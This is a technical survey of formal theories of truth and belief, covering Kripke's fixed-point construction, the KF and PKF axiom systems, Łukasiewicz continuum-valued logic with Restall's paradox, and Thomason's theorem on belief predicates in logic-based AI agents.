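The process has to end because a sentence that gains a value never loses or changes it. Kleene's rules give a complex sentence a value only when the existing values of its parts settle it, so filling more gaps cannot change that value. The two sets can therefore only grow, and eventually there are no more sentences to add. At that point, called a fixed point, φ and Tφ are either both true, both false, or both without a value. *The Central Theorems of Kripke's Theory of Truth*, a handout from an MIT course, reaches the same fixed point without infinite stages. It takes the smallest set of sentences closed under twelve rules, such as "if A is in the set, so is TA", and proves that this set never contains both a sentence and its negation.

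### Four sentences

The truth-teller, "this sentence is true", is a sentence τ equivalent to Tτ. A dash in the table means the sentence has no truth value.

| Sentence | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 = 0 | true | true | true | true |
| T(0 = 0) | – | true | true | true |
| the liar λ | – | – | – | – |
| the truth-teller τ | – | – | – | – |

The liar λ never gets a truth value in this construction, because λ can have a value only if Tλ has one, and that requires λ to have had a value at an earlier stage. The truth-teller never gets a value for the same reason. Under the revision rule for FS, the liar instead alternates between true and false forever.

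The infinite stages matter for sentences like McGee's Tω(0 = 0), which means that 0 = 0 is true with any number of T's in front of it. Its instances become true one at a time, at stages 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the general sentence has no value at any finite stage and becomes true at stage ω.

Unlike the liar, the truth-teller can get a truth value if the process starts with a different interpretation of T. If T is true of τ from the beginning, τ is true at every stage, and the process reaches a larger fixed point in which τ is true. Starting with T false of τ gives a fixed point in which τ is false. The liar has no value in any fixed point, because λ and Tλ would need the same value there, while λ is equivalent to ¬Tλ. Kripke calls a sentence *grounded* if it has a value in the smallest fixed point and *paradoxical* if it has no value in any, so the truth-teller is neither grounded nor paradoxical.

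Whether a sentence is grounded can depend on facts beyond its wording. In one of Kripke's examples, Dean asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts the same about Dean. If Dean has also said something true about Watergate, Nixon's claim is false. If everything else Nixon said about Watergate is false too, Dean's claim is true. If the facts were different, the same words could lead to a paradox. Kripke concludes that no test of a sentence's form or meaning could exclude the problematic sentences and keep the harmless ones.

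### Why the ordinary numbers survive

The construction uses the ordinary natural numbers throughout and enlarges only the sets attached to T. "For all x, φ(x)" is false only if φ(x) is false for some ordinary natural number, so at a fixed point it cannot be false while φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all true.

McGee's sentence γ, which is equivalent to ¬Tωγ, makes FS ω-inconsistent but causes no such problem in Kripke's construction. The sentences γ, Tγ, TTγ and so on all have the same status at a fixed point. If they were true, Tωγ would be true and γ false. If they were false, Tωγ would be false and γ true. Both cases are contradictory, so γ has no truth value.

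The drawback is that many harmless generalisations have no truth value either. The MIT handout gives the example "every true sentence is true". Its instance for the liar, "if λ is true, then λ is true", has no value, so the generalisation cannot be true, although it has no false instance. Supervaluations restore such laws, but only by making some disjunctions true when neither disjunct is true.

The language also cannot describe its own gaps. The liar sentence λ is not true, in the sense that no stage makes it true, but ¬Tλ, the sentence that would express this, has no truth value. Expressing it requires a richer language, and Kripke admits that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy" remains.

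### The Kripke–Feferman axioms

Kripke also describes a way to say in the same language that the liar sentence λ is not true. He "closes off" a fixed point by keeping its set of truths as it is and making T false of everything else. T is then an ordinary classical predicate, and ¬Tλ holds. Since λ is equivalent to ¬Tλ, λ holds too, even though T is false of it. T still applies only to the truths of the original fixed point, so it leaves out λ and other sentences that become true after closing off.

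KF describes these closed-off fixed points in classical logic. The version in Halbach and Horsten (2006), in *Axiomatizing Kripke's Theory of Truth*, starts from PA, allows induction over formulas that contain T, and adds these axioms for all sentences A and B:

- An equation is true exactly when it is correct, and its negation is true exactly when it is incorrect.
- ¬¬A is true exactly when A is.
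- "A and B" is true exactly when both are true, and its negation is true exactly when ¬A or ¬B is. There is a matching pair for "or".
- "For all x, A(x)" is true exactly when every instance is, and its negation is true exactly when the negation of some instance is. There is a matching pair for "some".
- TA is true exactly when A is true, and ¬TA is true exactly when ¬A is true.
- Only sentences are true.
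- Consistency: A and ¬A are never both true.

FS needs only one axiom for negation, that ¬A is true exactly when A is not. KF instead has a separate clause for the negation of each kind of sentence, which allows both A and ¬A to be untrue. The consistency axiom restores one direction of FS's axiom, that if ¬A is true then A is not. Adding the other direction as well would make KF inconsistent.

KF is much stronger than FS, which reaches only the finite levels of Tarski's hierarchy. According to Feferman's analysis, KF is as strong as the hierarchy extended through every level below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω), .... KF has an axiom for sentences of the form TA, whereas FS has only rules, which a proof can use only finitely many times. Every closed-off fixed point is a model of KF over the ordinary natural numbers, so KF is ω-consistent.

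### KF proves the liar

The consistency axiom has an awkward consequence. Since λ is the sentence ¬Tλ, KF can reason as follows:

1. Suppose that λ is true. Then ¬Tλ is true, because it is the same sentence.
2. By the axiom for ¬TA, ¬λ is true as well.
3. The consistency axiom rules out that λ and ¬λ are both true. So λ is not true: ¬Tλ.
4. But ¬Tλ is λ, so KF has proved λ.

KF therefore proves both the liar sentence λ and that λ is not true. This is not a contradiction, because KF has no rule of necessitation, which would lead from a proof of φ to Tφ. KF cannot have this rule, since applying it to λ would give Tλ and contradict line 3. Halbach and Horsten show that, given the other axioms, the consistency axiom is equivalent to factivity, the schema Tφ → φ for all sentences. The Kaplan–Montague argument then rules out necessitation for KF in general.

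Some logicians, including McGee, have favoured dropping the consistency axiom. KF then allows sentences to be both true and false and no longer proves λ. But one can then no longer always infer Tψ from T(φ → ψ) and Tφ, and adding both necessitation and co-necessitation makes the theory inconsistent. Classical logic proves "λ or Tλ" and "¬λ or ¬Tλ". Necessitation and the axioms turn the first into Tλ and the second into T¬λ. So "λ and ¬λ" is true, and co-necessitation yields a contradiction. Halbach and Horsten conclude that the problem comes from using classical logic to describe a predicate that does not obey it, and that the consistency axiom only makes the problem visible.

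### Asserting and calling true

Logicians call the theorems of KF its outer logic, and the sentences that KF proves to be true its inner logic. If KF proves Tφ, then φ is true in every fixed point, so the inner logic contains neither the liar nor its negation. William Reinhardt proposed taking only the inner logic seriously and treating the rest of KF as a means of deriving it, much as David Hilbert had hoped to treat infinitary mathematics as a means of proving finitary results. Reinhardt asked whether the rest of KF is dispensable, that is, whether there is always a proof of φ in which KF proves every line to be true whenever KF proves Tφ.

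Halbach and Horsten showed that the Kripke-Feferman theory (KF) proves some sentences true that it can derive only through steps it does not prove true. Their example is the sentence "Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent". KF proves this sentence, and because it also proves Tφ ↔ φ for each arithmetical φ, it proves that the sentence is true. But a proof of the sentence whose lines are all provably true could not use KF's main axioms. For instance, the axiom "¬¬A is true exactly when A is" has no value at any fixed point, because its instance for the liar has none. The few axioms that remain prove no arithmetic beyond PA, and PA cannot prove its own consistency.

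### PKF: reasoning inside the gaps

Halbach and Horsten's own theory, PKF (the P stands for "partial"), drops classical logic for sentences about truth. Its basic statements are inferences from some sentences to others. For an inference from A to B to hold, B must be true if A is true, and A must be false if B is false. The inference from λ to λ passes this test. But the conditional "if λ, then λ" means "¬λ or λ", which has no truth value. In PKF, we therefore cannot always turn an inference from A to B into the sentence "if A, then B". We also cannot always conclude ¬A when A leads to a contradiction.

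In exchange, the truth axioms become simpler. T passes through "and", "or", "all" and "some" in both directions, and TTA and TA follow from each other. PKF also recovers the full principle for negation as a pair of inferences, from "A is not true" to "¬A is true" and back. Rumfitt (2023), in *In defence of PKF*, uses these rules to work out the status of the liar. Each of the following sentences can be inferred from the one before it, and the other way round:

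Tλ, T(¬Tλ), ¬TTλ, ¬Tλ

So Tλ and ¬Tλ follow from each other. In classical logic that would be a contradiction, but in PKF it means only that λ lacks a value. PKF proves neither λ nor ¬λ.

In PKF, φ and Tφ can always be inferred from each other, even when φ is the liar sentence λ. PKF therefore proves φ exactly when it proves Tφ, whatever further axioms one adds. Naive reflection holds as this pair of inferences, although "Tλ if and only if λ" is not a theorem.

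PKF also avoids a defect of FS and KF, each of which refutes the statement that all its own theorems are true. KF does so because λ is one of its theorems. "Every theorem of PKF is true" holds at every fixed point. If φ is a theorem, then φ and Tφ are both true there, and if φ is not a theorem, the statement holds trivially for φ. Adding the statement to PKF therefore produces no contradiction. PKF cannot prove it, since that would amount to proving its own consistency.

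The price is strength.

| Theory | Levels of Tarski's hierarchy matched | Model over the ordinary numbers | Proves φ exactly when it proves Tφ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FS | all below ω | no | yes |
| PKF | all below ω^ω | yes | yes |
| KF | all below ε₀ | yes | no |

Climbing the hierarchy requires induction along infinite orderings. PKF can prove this induction as a rule up to ω, ω², ω³ and so on, but the usual proof for longer orderings requires classical reasoning about T. Feferman objected more broadly that in partial logic "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning can be carried on". Halbach and Horsten reply that PKF proves "A or not A" for every arithmetical sentence and every sentence in the levels it recovers, so mathematicians can still reason classically with those sentences. By 2011 Halbach thought PKF's drawbacks were substantial, and Horsten recommended it only until a better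 theory was found.

Rumfitt defends PKF as an account of what "true" means rather than as a tool for proving arithmetic. On P. F. Strawson's view, a sentence is true if things are as it states them to be. If the liar states nothing, then "the liar is true" states nothing, and neither does "the liar is not true". Yet anyone who accepts this will want to add that the liar is not true, because it states nothing. Rumfitt holds that this remark uses a second sense of "true", which arises when one reflects on the first. This is a plausible reading of ordinary speech, but it confirms Kripke's admission that one has to step outside the theory to describe its gaps.

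### An agent that asserts what it does not call true

An agent that asserts whatever KF proves, and uses T for what it counts as true, will assert both λ and that λ is not true. This does not affect its arithmetic, because what it asserts and what it counts as true agree on every arithmetical sentence. It does create a difficulty for a later self or a successor that has to decide which of the agent's conclusions to accept.

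If the successor accepts everything the KF agent has proved, it accepts sentences that the agent counts as untrue. The KF agent can identify a specific theorem of its own that is untrue. An agent based on FS is also committed to having untrue theorems, but it can prove each particular theorem true.

A more cautious successor could accept φ only when the agent has proved Tφ. This is safe by KF's own standard, because φ follows from Tφ by factivity. But Halbach and Horsten's answer to Reinhardt also applies to this successor, which would accept that PA is consistent but reject the axioms the agent used to prove it. The successor would have to either take the result on trust or reason from premises that it does not count as true.

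An agent based on PKF has no such double standard, and it can consistently believe that all its theorems are true. PKF is therefore the better model for self-trust, despite its weaker arithmetic. However, the agent cannot assert that a sentence lacks a truth value. It can infer λ and ¬λ from each other, but it cannot tell a successor that λ has no truth value, as opposed to one the agent has not yet found. And since gaps can depend on the facts, as with Nixon and Dean, a designer could not remove the affected sentences in advance.

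Kripke suggested that his method might also cover belief if we read "the agent believes the sentence A" as "the sentence 'the agent believes that A' is true". Gaps in the truth predicate would then produce gaps in what the agent can report about its own beliefs.

KF and PKF are both consistent and ω-consistent. KF is compositional except that a sentence and its negation can both be untrue, and it keeps only the factivity half of naive reflection (if a sentence is true, then what it says holds). PKF is compositional in a logic with gaps. It lets us infer that a sentence is true from the sentence itself, and the sentence from the claim that it is true, but it can't prove the corresponding biconditional for every sentence.

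## Continuum-valued logic: every sentence equivalent to its own truth

In PKF, λ and Tλ follow from each other, but the biconditional "Tλ if and only if λ" has no truth value. Łukasiewicz logic makes this biconditional and every other instance of the T-schema fully true by giving each sentence a degree of truth, a real number from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true). The liar gets ½. This works for any finite collection of sentences but fails for a sentence that quantifies over infinitely many sentences built from itself.

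The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz started with three truth values. Smith (2010) recounts in *Curry's paradox, Łukasiewicz, and Field* that Łukasiewicz rejected determinism and wanted a third status for statements about a future that is not yet settled. Later versions added more values, and the continuum-valued version uses every number from 0 to 1.

### The rules

Let v(A) be the value of A. The rules are:

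- ¬A has value 1 − v(A).
- A → B has value 1 if v(A) ≤ v(B), and otherwise 1 − v(A) + v(B).
- The strong conjunction A ⊗ B has value v(A) + v(B) − 1, or 0 if that is negative.
- The strong disjunction A ⊕ B has value v(A) + v(B), or 1 if that is more than 1.
- "For all x, A(x)" has as its value the infimum of the values of the instances, the largest number that none of them falls below.
- "For some x, A(x)" has their supremum, the smallest number that none of them exceeds.
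- TA has the same value as A.

Continuum-valued logic also has weak versions of "and" and "or", which take the smaller and the larger of the two values, respectively. Only sentences with value 1 count as assertible. A biconditional has value 1 exactly when its two sides have equal values, so every instance of the T-schema has value 1. Replacing φ with Tφ anywhere inside a longer sentence also leaves the longer sentence's value unchanged.

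The strong conjunction of a sentence with itself can have a lower value than the sentence alone. If v(A) = 0.9, then A ⊗ A has value 0.8, three copies of A have value 0.7, and ten copies have value 0. An argument that uses a premise twice can therefore guarantee a lower value for its conclusion than one that uses it once.

Łukasiewicz logic blocks a paradox that Haskell Curry published in 1942, which does not involve negation. Let κ be equivalent to "if κ is true, then 0 = 1". Then κ implies that κ implies 0 = 1. The classical rule of contraction merges the two uses of κ, so κ implies 0 = 1. Since κ is equivalent to that conditional, κ holds, and 0 = 1 follows. In Łukasiewicz logic, κ has value ½. The sentence κ → (κ → (0 = 1)) has value 1, but κ → (0 = 1) has value ½, so contraction fails.

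### Values for paradoxical sentences

To find the value of a self-referential sentence, one solves an equation. The liar needs v = 1 − v, so v = ½.

With only the values 0, ½ and 1, a strengthened liar brings the paradox back. *Infinitesimally False*, a LessWrong post by Abram Demski and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, builds one by adding the sentence to itself before negating it, so that γ is equivalent to ¬(Tγ ⊕ Tγ). In the three-valued logic, γ amounts to "this sentence is neither true nor half-true". A value of 0 would make γ's value 1, and a value of ½ or 1 would make it 0. If γ can take any value v from 0 to 1, then v = 1 − 2v has the solution ⅓.

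| Sentence | Equation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| the liar | v = 1 − v | ½ |
| the strengthened liar γ | v = 1 − 2v | ⅓ |
| "If this sentence is true, it is not true" | v = 2 − 2v | ⅔ |
| "If this sentence is true, so is the liar" | v = 3/2 − v | ¾ |
| the truth-teller | v = v | any |

No finite number of values is enough to make every sentence equivalent to its own truth. Bacon (2011), in *Curry's paradox and ω-inconsistency*, shows why using a family of sentences due to Shaw-Kwei. The nth sentence is equivalent to a chain of n conditionals, "if I am true, then if I am true, …, then 0 = 1". Its value must be n/(n + 1), which a logic with n + 1 evenly spaced values does not contain.

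Even with a continuum of truth values, some imaginable liar sentences have no consistent value. "This sentence has value exactly 0" would have value 1 if its value were 0, and value 0 otherwise. The logic avoids this paradox because its connectives cannot express such a sudden jump. They can express close approximations, and the corresponding liars have values close to 0. A reply in the comments on *Infinitesimally False* acknowledges that this is a real compromise, though a smaller one than many other theories require.

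### Why finite sets always have a solution

A theorem of L. E. J. Brouwer explains why the equations above all had solutions. In *The liar paradox and fuzzy logic*, Hájek, Paris and Shepherdson (2000) asked whether one can add a truth predicate with the full T-schema to Peano arithmetic in this logic. Clemens (2008) outlines their argument in the *Minutes* of a University of Connecticut seminar. Let ψ₁, …, ψₙ be any sentences, which may refer to their own truth or to one another's.

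1. Guess values x₁, …, xₙ for Tψ₁, …, Tψₙ, and let T have value 0 for every other sentence.
2. Use the rules to calculate the values of ψ₁, …, ψₙ over the ordinary numbers. This turns the n guesses into n new numbers between 0 and 1.
3. The new numbers depend continuously on the guesses, because small changes in the guesses make only small changes in the results.
4. Brouwer's theorem says that a continuous function from an n-dimensional cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. At that point each guess equals the calculated value, so Tψ and ψ agree for all n sentences.

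For a single sentence, this means a continuous curve running from the left side of a square to the right must meet the diagonal. The liar's curve, 1 − x, meets it at ½. Classical logic has only the endpoints 0 and 1, so the liar's curve has no crossing point there.

A proof uses only finitely many instances of the T-schema, and those instances have a model over the ordinary natural numbers. The theory with every instance is therefore consistent and proves no false arithmetic. Restall (1995), in *Arithmetic and Truth in Łukasiewicz's Infinitely Valued Logic*, also showed that sentences without T never take intermediate values, so arithmetic stays classical.

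But the argument does not show that a single assignment works for all sentences at once. With infinitely many sentences, Brouwer's method requires that finitely many of the guesses determine each result to within any chosen margin. "Every sentence in this list is true" violates that requirement when the list is infinite, because one false sentence, however far down, gives the whole claim the value 0.

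### Restall's sequence

Restall found a sentence that exploits this gap. It heads an infinite sequence:

- a₀ is equivalent to "for some n > 0, aₙ is not true".
- aₙ is aₙ₋₁ ⊗ a₀, so it contains n + 1 copies of a₀.

The definition looks circular, but a computer can write down the code of aₙ from n and the code of a₀, so the diagonal lemma supplies the sentence. No real number can be its value:

1. Suppose v(a₀) = 1. Strong conjunction loses nothing when both sides have value 1, so every aₙ has value 1. Then "for some n > 0, aₙ is not true" has value 0, and so does a₀.
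2. Suppose instead that v(a₀) = 1 − δ for some δ > 0. Each copy of a₀ costs δ, so v(aₙ) is 1 − (n + 1)δ until it reaches 0. It does reach 0, however small δ is. Then "for some n > 0, aₙ is not true" has value 1, and so does a₀.

If the sequence were cut short so that a₀ referred only to a₁, …, aₖ, the value of a₀ would be (k + 1)/(k + 2). This value approaches 1 as k grows, but 1 is not a solution for the full sequence.

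The theory is still consistent, because it has models with non-standard numbers. In any such model, the second case still rules out every value below 1, since an ordinary n is enough to bring aₙ down to 0. So a₀ has value 1 in every model, and so do a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. But a₀ says that some aₙ is not true, and that n can only be non-standard. The theory is therefore ω-inconsistent. An agent that reasoned this way would call each aₙ true when asked about it, but would also be certain that some aₙ is not true.

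McGee's sentence γ says that putting some number of T's in front of it gives an untrue sentence. It has value ½ here because adding T never changes a value, so McGee's theorem about FS is not the cause.

### The rule responsible

Restall's argument concerns values. Bacon gives a derivation by rules of inference, which also assumes that T can move in and out of a conditional. Applied to a₀, it runs:

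1. If a₀, then for some n, aₙ is not true (definition of a₀).
2. For some n, if a₀, then aₙ is not true (moving "some" outside the conditional).
3. For some n, aₙ₊₁ is not true, because "if a₀, then not aₙ" is equivalent to the negation of aₙ ⊗ a₀.
4. a₀ (definition of a₀).

Bacon blames step 2. The step is valid in Łukasiewicz logic because "some" takes a supremum, so "for some n, φ(n)" can be completely true although no instance is. The step is not valid in intuitionistic and relevant logics, but they have contraction, so Curry's paradox rules them out. Bacon identifies two fairly strong parts of Łukasiewicz logic in which the step is also not valid, and leaves open whether either can support the T-schema over the ordinary numbers.

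Changing the quantifiers instead makes matters worse, because one sentence is then enough for a contradiction. Fjellstad and Olsen (2020), in *IKT^ω and Łukasiewicz-Models*, consider reading "some" as an infinite strong disjunction, which adds up the values of all the instances and caps the total at 1. Take a sentence l equivalent to "it is not the case that for some x, l is true", where x does not occur in "l is true". If l has any value above 0, infinitely many copies of it add up to 1, so l has value 0. If l has value 0, the copies add up to 0, so l has value 1.

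### Adding the compositional laws

Here too, the T-schema proves each instance of the compositional laws but not the general laws. Hájek and colleagues proved that adding those laws as axioms makes the theory inconsistent. They used a relative of Restall's sentence, but his sequence also shows how the contradiction arises:

1. The theory already gives a₀ value 1, so Ta₀ has value 1 too.
2. The general law for ⊗ says that, for every n, aₙ₊₁ is exactly as true as aₙ ⊗ a₀. Since a₀ costs nothing, if aₙ is true, so is aₙ₊₁.
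3. By induction, every aₙ is true.
4. But a₀ says that some aₙ is not true.

Without the general law, truth could fail somewhere among the non-standard numbers. The law rules this out because it covers those numbers too. Step 3 applies induction to a formula containing T, and Smith notes that one could resist the result by forbidding this. That restriction would be natural for someone who thinks "true" is only a device for quotation and expresses no genuine property, but it does not affect Restall's result.

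Yatabe, who defends ω-inconsistent theories, does not think the failure of the general laws is serious, because every instance about a real sentence still holds. Barrio and Da Re reply that the laws themselves are not fully true in any model, because of the same non-standard "sentences" they object to in FS. They consider this another oddity of ω-inconsistency, but not enough by itself to refute the theory.

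### Field's verdict

In his 2008 book *Saving Truth from Paradox*, Hartry Field judged the version without quantifiers "in some ways the most successful theory" he had considered so far. Like Kripke's theory, it makes φ and Tφ interchangeable, but it also has a reasonable conditional, so it contains the whole T-schema. The values of a compound sentence's parts always determine its value. Field proved that one can add such a truth predicate to any suitable quantifier-free language without changing the value of any sentence that lacks T.

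He abandoned the logic because he could not extend it to quantifiers without ω-inconsistency or something just as bad. Doing without quantifiers is a serious restriction, since "everything she said is true" needs one, and such generalisations are a main reason for having a truth predicate. Smith adds that nobody has explained what the intermediate values mean. Degrees make some sense for vague claims such as "that box is small", since one box can be smaller than another, but the liar is not vague in that way.

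Field (2025), in *Revisionism Revisited*, keeps much of the logic by recalculating the values of conditionals in stages, somewhat as the revision rule for FS recalculates truth, while leaving the ordinary numbers unchanged. He uses Brouwer's theorem to choose starting values, so that sentences that do not depend on quantifiers keep the same value throughout and obey all the laws of Łukasiewicz logic. The value of Restall's sentence never settles. The system also includes a general compositional law for the conditional, which Leitgeb had left open for Field's earlier theory. Oddly, for a Restall sentence R, "R or not R" is valid although R and its negation each lead to a contradiction.

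### An infinitesimal shortfall

Demski and Garriga-Alonso think Field gave up too soon. Łukasiewicz logic handles each strengthened liar by adding more values, so they propose to answer Restall by adding values between the real numbers. If a₀ falls short of 1 by an infinitesimal ε, a positive quantity smaller than every ordinary positive fraction, then no finite number of copies brings aₙ down to 0. Paul Christiano's reflective probability similarly uses credences infinitesimally below 1.

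Infinitesimals make the quantifiers harder to define, because some sequences no longer have an infimum. Among the real numbers, the sequence 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on has infimum 0. Once infinitesimals exist, ε lies below every member of the sequence, but so do 2ε and 3ε, and there is no largest such value. The post therefore takes an infinite number N from nonstandard analysis, a version of calculus with infinitesimals. N obeys the ordinary laws of arithmetic, and "for all" now takes the minimum over the numbers up to N.

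The value of a₀ follows from the earlier formula. The smallest value in the sequence belongs to a_N, which contains N + 1 copies of a₀ and so has value 1 − (N + 1)ε. Since a₀ denies that all the aₙ are true:

1 − ε = 1 − (1 − (N + 1)ε) = (N + 1)ε

The solution is ε = 1/(N + 2). The post gives 1/(N + 1) because it counts n copies of a₀ in aₙ, but its own definition gives n + 1. The slip does not affect the idea.

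The authors doubt whether the result is still a theory of all the numbers. If the quantifiers range only over numbers up to N, addition is defined for at most N numbers, whereas in Peano arithmetic every number has a successor. The theory might even prove that there are fewer than N numbers, in which case it could not name the limit of its own quantifiers. They also suspect that they may have found only a series of theories, each able to express truth for the smaller ones but not for itself, which would be Tarski's hierarchy again.

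The doubt is well founded, because the solution requires a last number. Without one, (n + 1)ε would exceed 1 for some n. Then aₙ would have value 0, a₀ would have value 1, and Restall's contradiction would return. And the exception a₀ refers to still lies at an infinite position in the sequence, as it does in the non-standard models of the original theory.

The authors describe the post as mostly for fun, but Demski sees a possible use in interpretability, which means working out what an AI system is thinking about. If no theory of meaning can cover itself, people might be able to interpret only systems less capable than they are. A theory of truth that applied to its own language would remove one reason for that worry.

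Łukasiewicz truth over the real numbers is consistent and fully satisfies naive reflection, but it is ω-inconsistent. It is compositional for each particular sentence, but adding the general compositional laws makes it inconsistent.

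## Belief predicates in logic-based AI

A theory of belief does not need factivity, the principle that whatever is believed is true, because a believer can be wrong. But by Thomason's theorem, the liar paradox still arises if an agent merely believes that its beliefs are true. The theorem is directly relevant to logic-based AI, in which a system stores its beliefs as logical sentences and reasons by proving theorems from them. Here an agent either believes a sentence or does not, with no degrees of belief.

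### Operator or predicate

Like truth, belief can be treated as an operator, as in modal logic, or as a predicate of sentences. Both allow nested beliefs, such as "I believe that Alice believes that I have the ace of hearts". But only a predicate can apply to a variable that ranges over sentences, and a designer needs such variables to express "everything my other module believes is true". Bolander's *Logical Theories for Agent Introspection* (2003) gives further examples, including "some of my beliefs are false" and "Alice knows at least as much about skiing as I do".

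Bolander also describes a robot that knows the positions of a black, a dotted and a white block. Someone adds a striped block without telling the robot, and a user asks it to put the striped block on the dotted one. The robot should notice that it does not know where the striped block is, and ask. With an operator, it can express only that, for each object x, it does not know whether the striped block is on x or x is on the striped block, whereas a predicate lets it express that it knows nothing about a striped block.

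A hierarchy of levels like Tarski's does not let us express these sentences either. Perlis, in *Languages with Self-Reference I* (1985), considers "John has a false belief". If we don't know the belief's level, we have to say that John has a false belief at level 1, or at level 2, and so on without end, so we could never finish asking a system whether it is true.

### Thomason's theorem

Let Bφ mean that the agent believes φ, with B a predicate. Thomason's premises, as Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, reports them, are:

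- The agent believes arithmetic and every logical truth.
- If it believes φ → ψ and φ, it believes ψ.
- If it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ.
- For every φ, it believes "if I believe φ, then φ".

None of these requires any belief about the outside world to be true. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence λ equivalent to "I do not believe λ", and the proof runs:

1. B(λ ↔ ¬Bλ) (the agent believes arithmetic, which proves this)
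2. B(Bλ → λ) (it believes that its beliefs are correct)
3. B(¬Bλ) (from 1 and 2, since believing λ would imply not believing it)
4. Bλ (from 1 and 3)
5. B(Bλ) (from 4, because it knows what it believes)
6. The agent believes both Bλ and ¬Bλ, and therefore every sentence.

This is the Kaplan–Montague argument carried out within the agent's beliefs. Those beliefs are inconsistent, but a theory that describes the agent by these four premises is consistent, because an agent that believes every sentence satisfies them all.

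The last premise expresses self-trust, so a designer would want to keep it if possible. Perlis suspects that the problem lies instead in the assumption that an agent can survey all its beliefs at once and add the result to them. Suppose an agent has exactly two beliefs and notices this. As soon as it believes "I have exactly two beliefs", it has three, and the new one is false. "I have at least two beliefs" would have stayed true. Perlis therefore calls a theory *dynamic* if an agent can add particular beliefs without giving up its general beliefs about its own reasoning, and *static* if it cannot. He also mentions a hierarchy of theories, each about the one before it, but leaves it for others to explore.

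### Why modal logic escapes

Replacing the predicate with an operator makes all four premises consistent, even with factivity added, because the usual versions of modal logic cannot form λ. Perlis showed that modal operators are no safer than predicates once the logic can express substitution, the operation behind the diagonal lemma. He thinks a reasoner needs to be able to express substitution, for instance to understand "if you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr. Smith', I would have known who you meant".

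Most AI researchers chose operators anyway. Bolander said in an interview (Muehlhauser 2014, *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*) that he had come to prefer them too, partly because reasoning with them often takes less computation. He also doubted that agents would do much worse without self-reference. Children start to master beliefs about beliefs at around age 4 and the next level at around 7 or 8, and adults seldom go beyond the third or fourth level. A robot with a similar limit could still do well in most social situations.

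This argument works well for reasoning about other people's minds, but it does not cover self-trust. Expressing "Whatever I conclude tomorrow will be right" requires a variable rather than deep nesting, because the agent cannot list tomorrow's conclusions today.

### Keeping the predicate and restricting the principles

Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque (1986) kept the predicate but applied the principles of knowledge only to translations of modal-logic sentences. In these translations, the predicate always applies to a quoted sentence, never to a bare variable. The result is consistent, but the principles no longer cover generalizations such as "everything my other module believes is true", which were a main reason for having a predicate.

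Bolander's *Restricted truth predicates in first-order logic* strengthens this result. It examines for which sentences φ one can add T⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ, without contradiction, to any consistent theory that does not mention T. If T means "the agent believes", these biconditionals describe an agent that believes a permitted sentence exactly when it is true, and they imply Thomason's premises restricted to those sentences.

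Bolander traces which sentences each sentence depends on for its truth value. A conjunction depends on its parts, a generalisation on its instances, and T⌜φ⌝ on φ. If every chain of dependence ends, one can assign truth values from the bottom up. He proves that this method works for all sentences in which T never applies to a variable, and for no larger set. The sentence "'"The cat is on the mat" is not true' is true" is therefore safe. But if a sentence that generalises over truths were permitted, one of its instances would be about the sentence itself, and the chain would never end.

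Perlis's repair allows variables but replaces the T-schema with T⌜φ⌝ ↔ φ*, where φ* is φ with each "ψ is not true" changed to "not-ψ is true". Adding this schema to a consistent theory preserves consistency. For the liar, it implies only that the liar is true exactly when its negation is true. The agent loses the usual equivalence for "the liar is not true". As in KF, it may be able to assert that sentence without being able to call it true.

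Bolander's second theorem permits T with a variable as long as no negation applies to it. It therefore again permits "everything my other module believes is true". It still excludes "nothing in the error log is true", rightly, because that is a liar sentence if it is the only entry in the log. It also excludes "some of my beliefs are not true", one of the sentences that first made predicates attractive, which is a liar sentence when it is the agent's only belief.

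As stated, however, the theorem permits too much, since it also covers "χ is not true" for every quoted sentence χ. Let χ be "everything my other module believes is true", and suppose the module's only belief is "χ is not true". Both sentences are permitted, but χ is now equivalent to its own negation. The theorem becomes correct if it permits "χ is not true" only when χ never applies T to a variable, even inside its own quotations. The example is also a warning to designers, because neither sentence is paradoxical by itself and the contradiction depends on what the other module believes.

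### Which patterns of possible worlds allow a belief predicate

Halbach, Leitgeb and Welch (2003), in *Possible-Worlds Semantics for Modal Notions Conceived as Predicates*, keep every sentence instead of restricting them, and ask what the agent's situation must be like. They use the standard picture of belief in modal logic, in which each possible world has access to the worlds that the agent there cannot rule out. The agent believes exactly the sentences that are true in all of those worlds.

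When belief is an operator, one can always work out what the agent believes by starting from short sentences and moving to longer ones. This method fails when belief is a predicate, because a short sentence such as "I believe everything on this list" may be about longer sentences or about itself. One must instead find sets of believed sentences for all worlds at once, and these sets must be compatible with one another. The lecture slides *Possible Worlds* show that no such sets exist for many patterns of access between worlds.

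| Pattern of access | Can B be a predicate? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One world, with access to itself | no | "I do not believe this sentence" |
| Two worlds, each with access to the other | no | "I do not believe that I believe this sentence" |
| 0 → 1 → 2 → … without end | no | McGee's theorem |
| Each number has access to all larger ones | no | the Yablo–Visser paradox |
| … → 2 → 1 → 0 | yes | |

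In the two-world pattern, λ causes no contradiction, since it can be true in one world and false in the other. But "I believe that I believe γ" holds in a world exactly when γ holds in that world, because two steps lead back to where they started. A sentence γ equivalent to the negation of "I believe that I believe γ" is therefore a liar sentence.

In the last pattern, world 0 has access to no world, so no accessible world makes any sentence false, and the agent there believes every sentence. These beliefs determine what is true in world 0, which determines the beliefs in world 1, and so on. The liar λ is false in world 0, true in world 1, and continues to alternate. The worlds correspond to the stages of the revision rule for FS, with "believed" in place of "true" and a first guess that includes every sentence.

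The general theorem is that a belief predicate exists, whatever the other facts in each world, if and only if no path of access goes on forever. A loop counts as an endless path, but so does 0 → 1 → 2 → …, which contains no loop. The predicate can therefore fail to exist even without circularity. Halbach and Leigh (2024), in *Possible-Worlds Semantics*, trace most paradoxes to endless paths rather than to circles for this reason.

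If every path ends, one can build the predicate backwards from the dead ends, as in the example. The other half of the proof uses Löb's theorem. Let B⁺φ mean that Bφ, BBφ, BBBφ and so on all hold, so that φ is true in every world reachable in one or more steps. A single sentence can express this, as Tω did for truth. B⁺ obeys the laws of provability, including Löb's theorem in the form "if B⁺(B⁺φ → φ), then B⁺φ".

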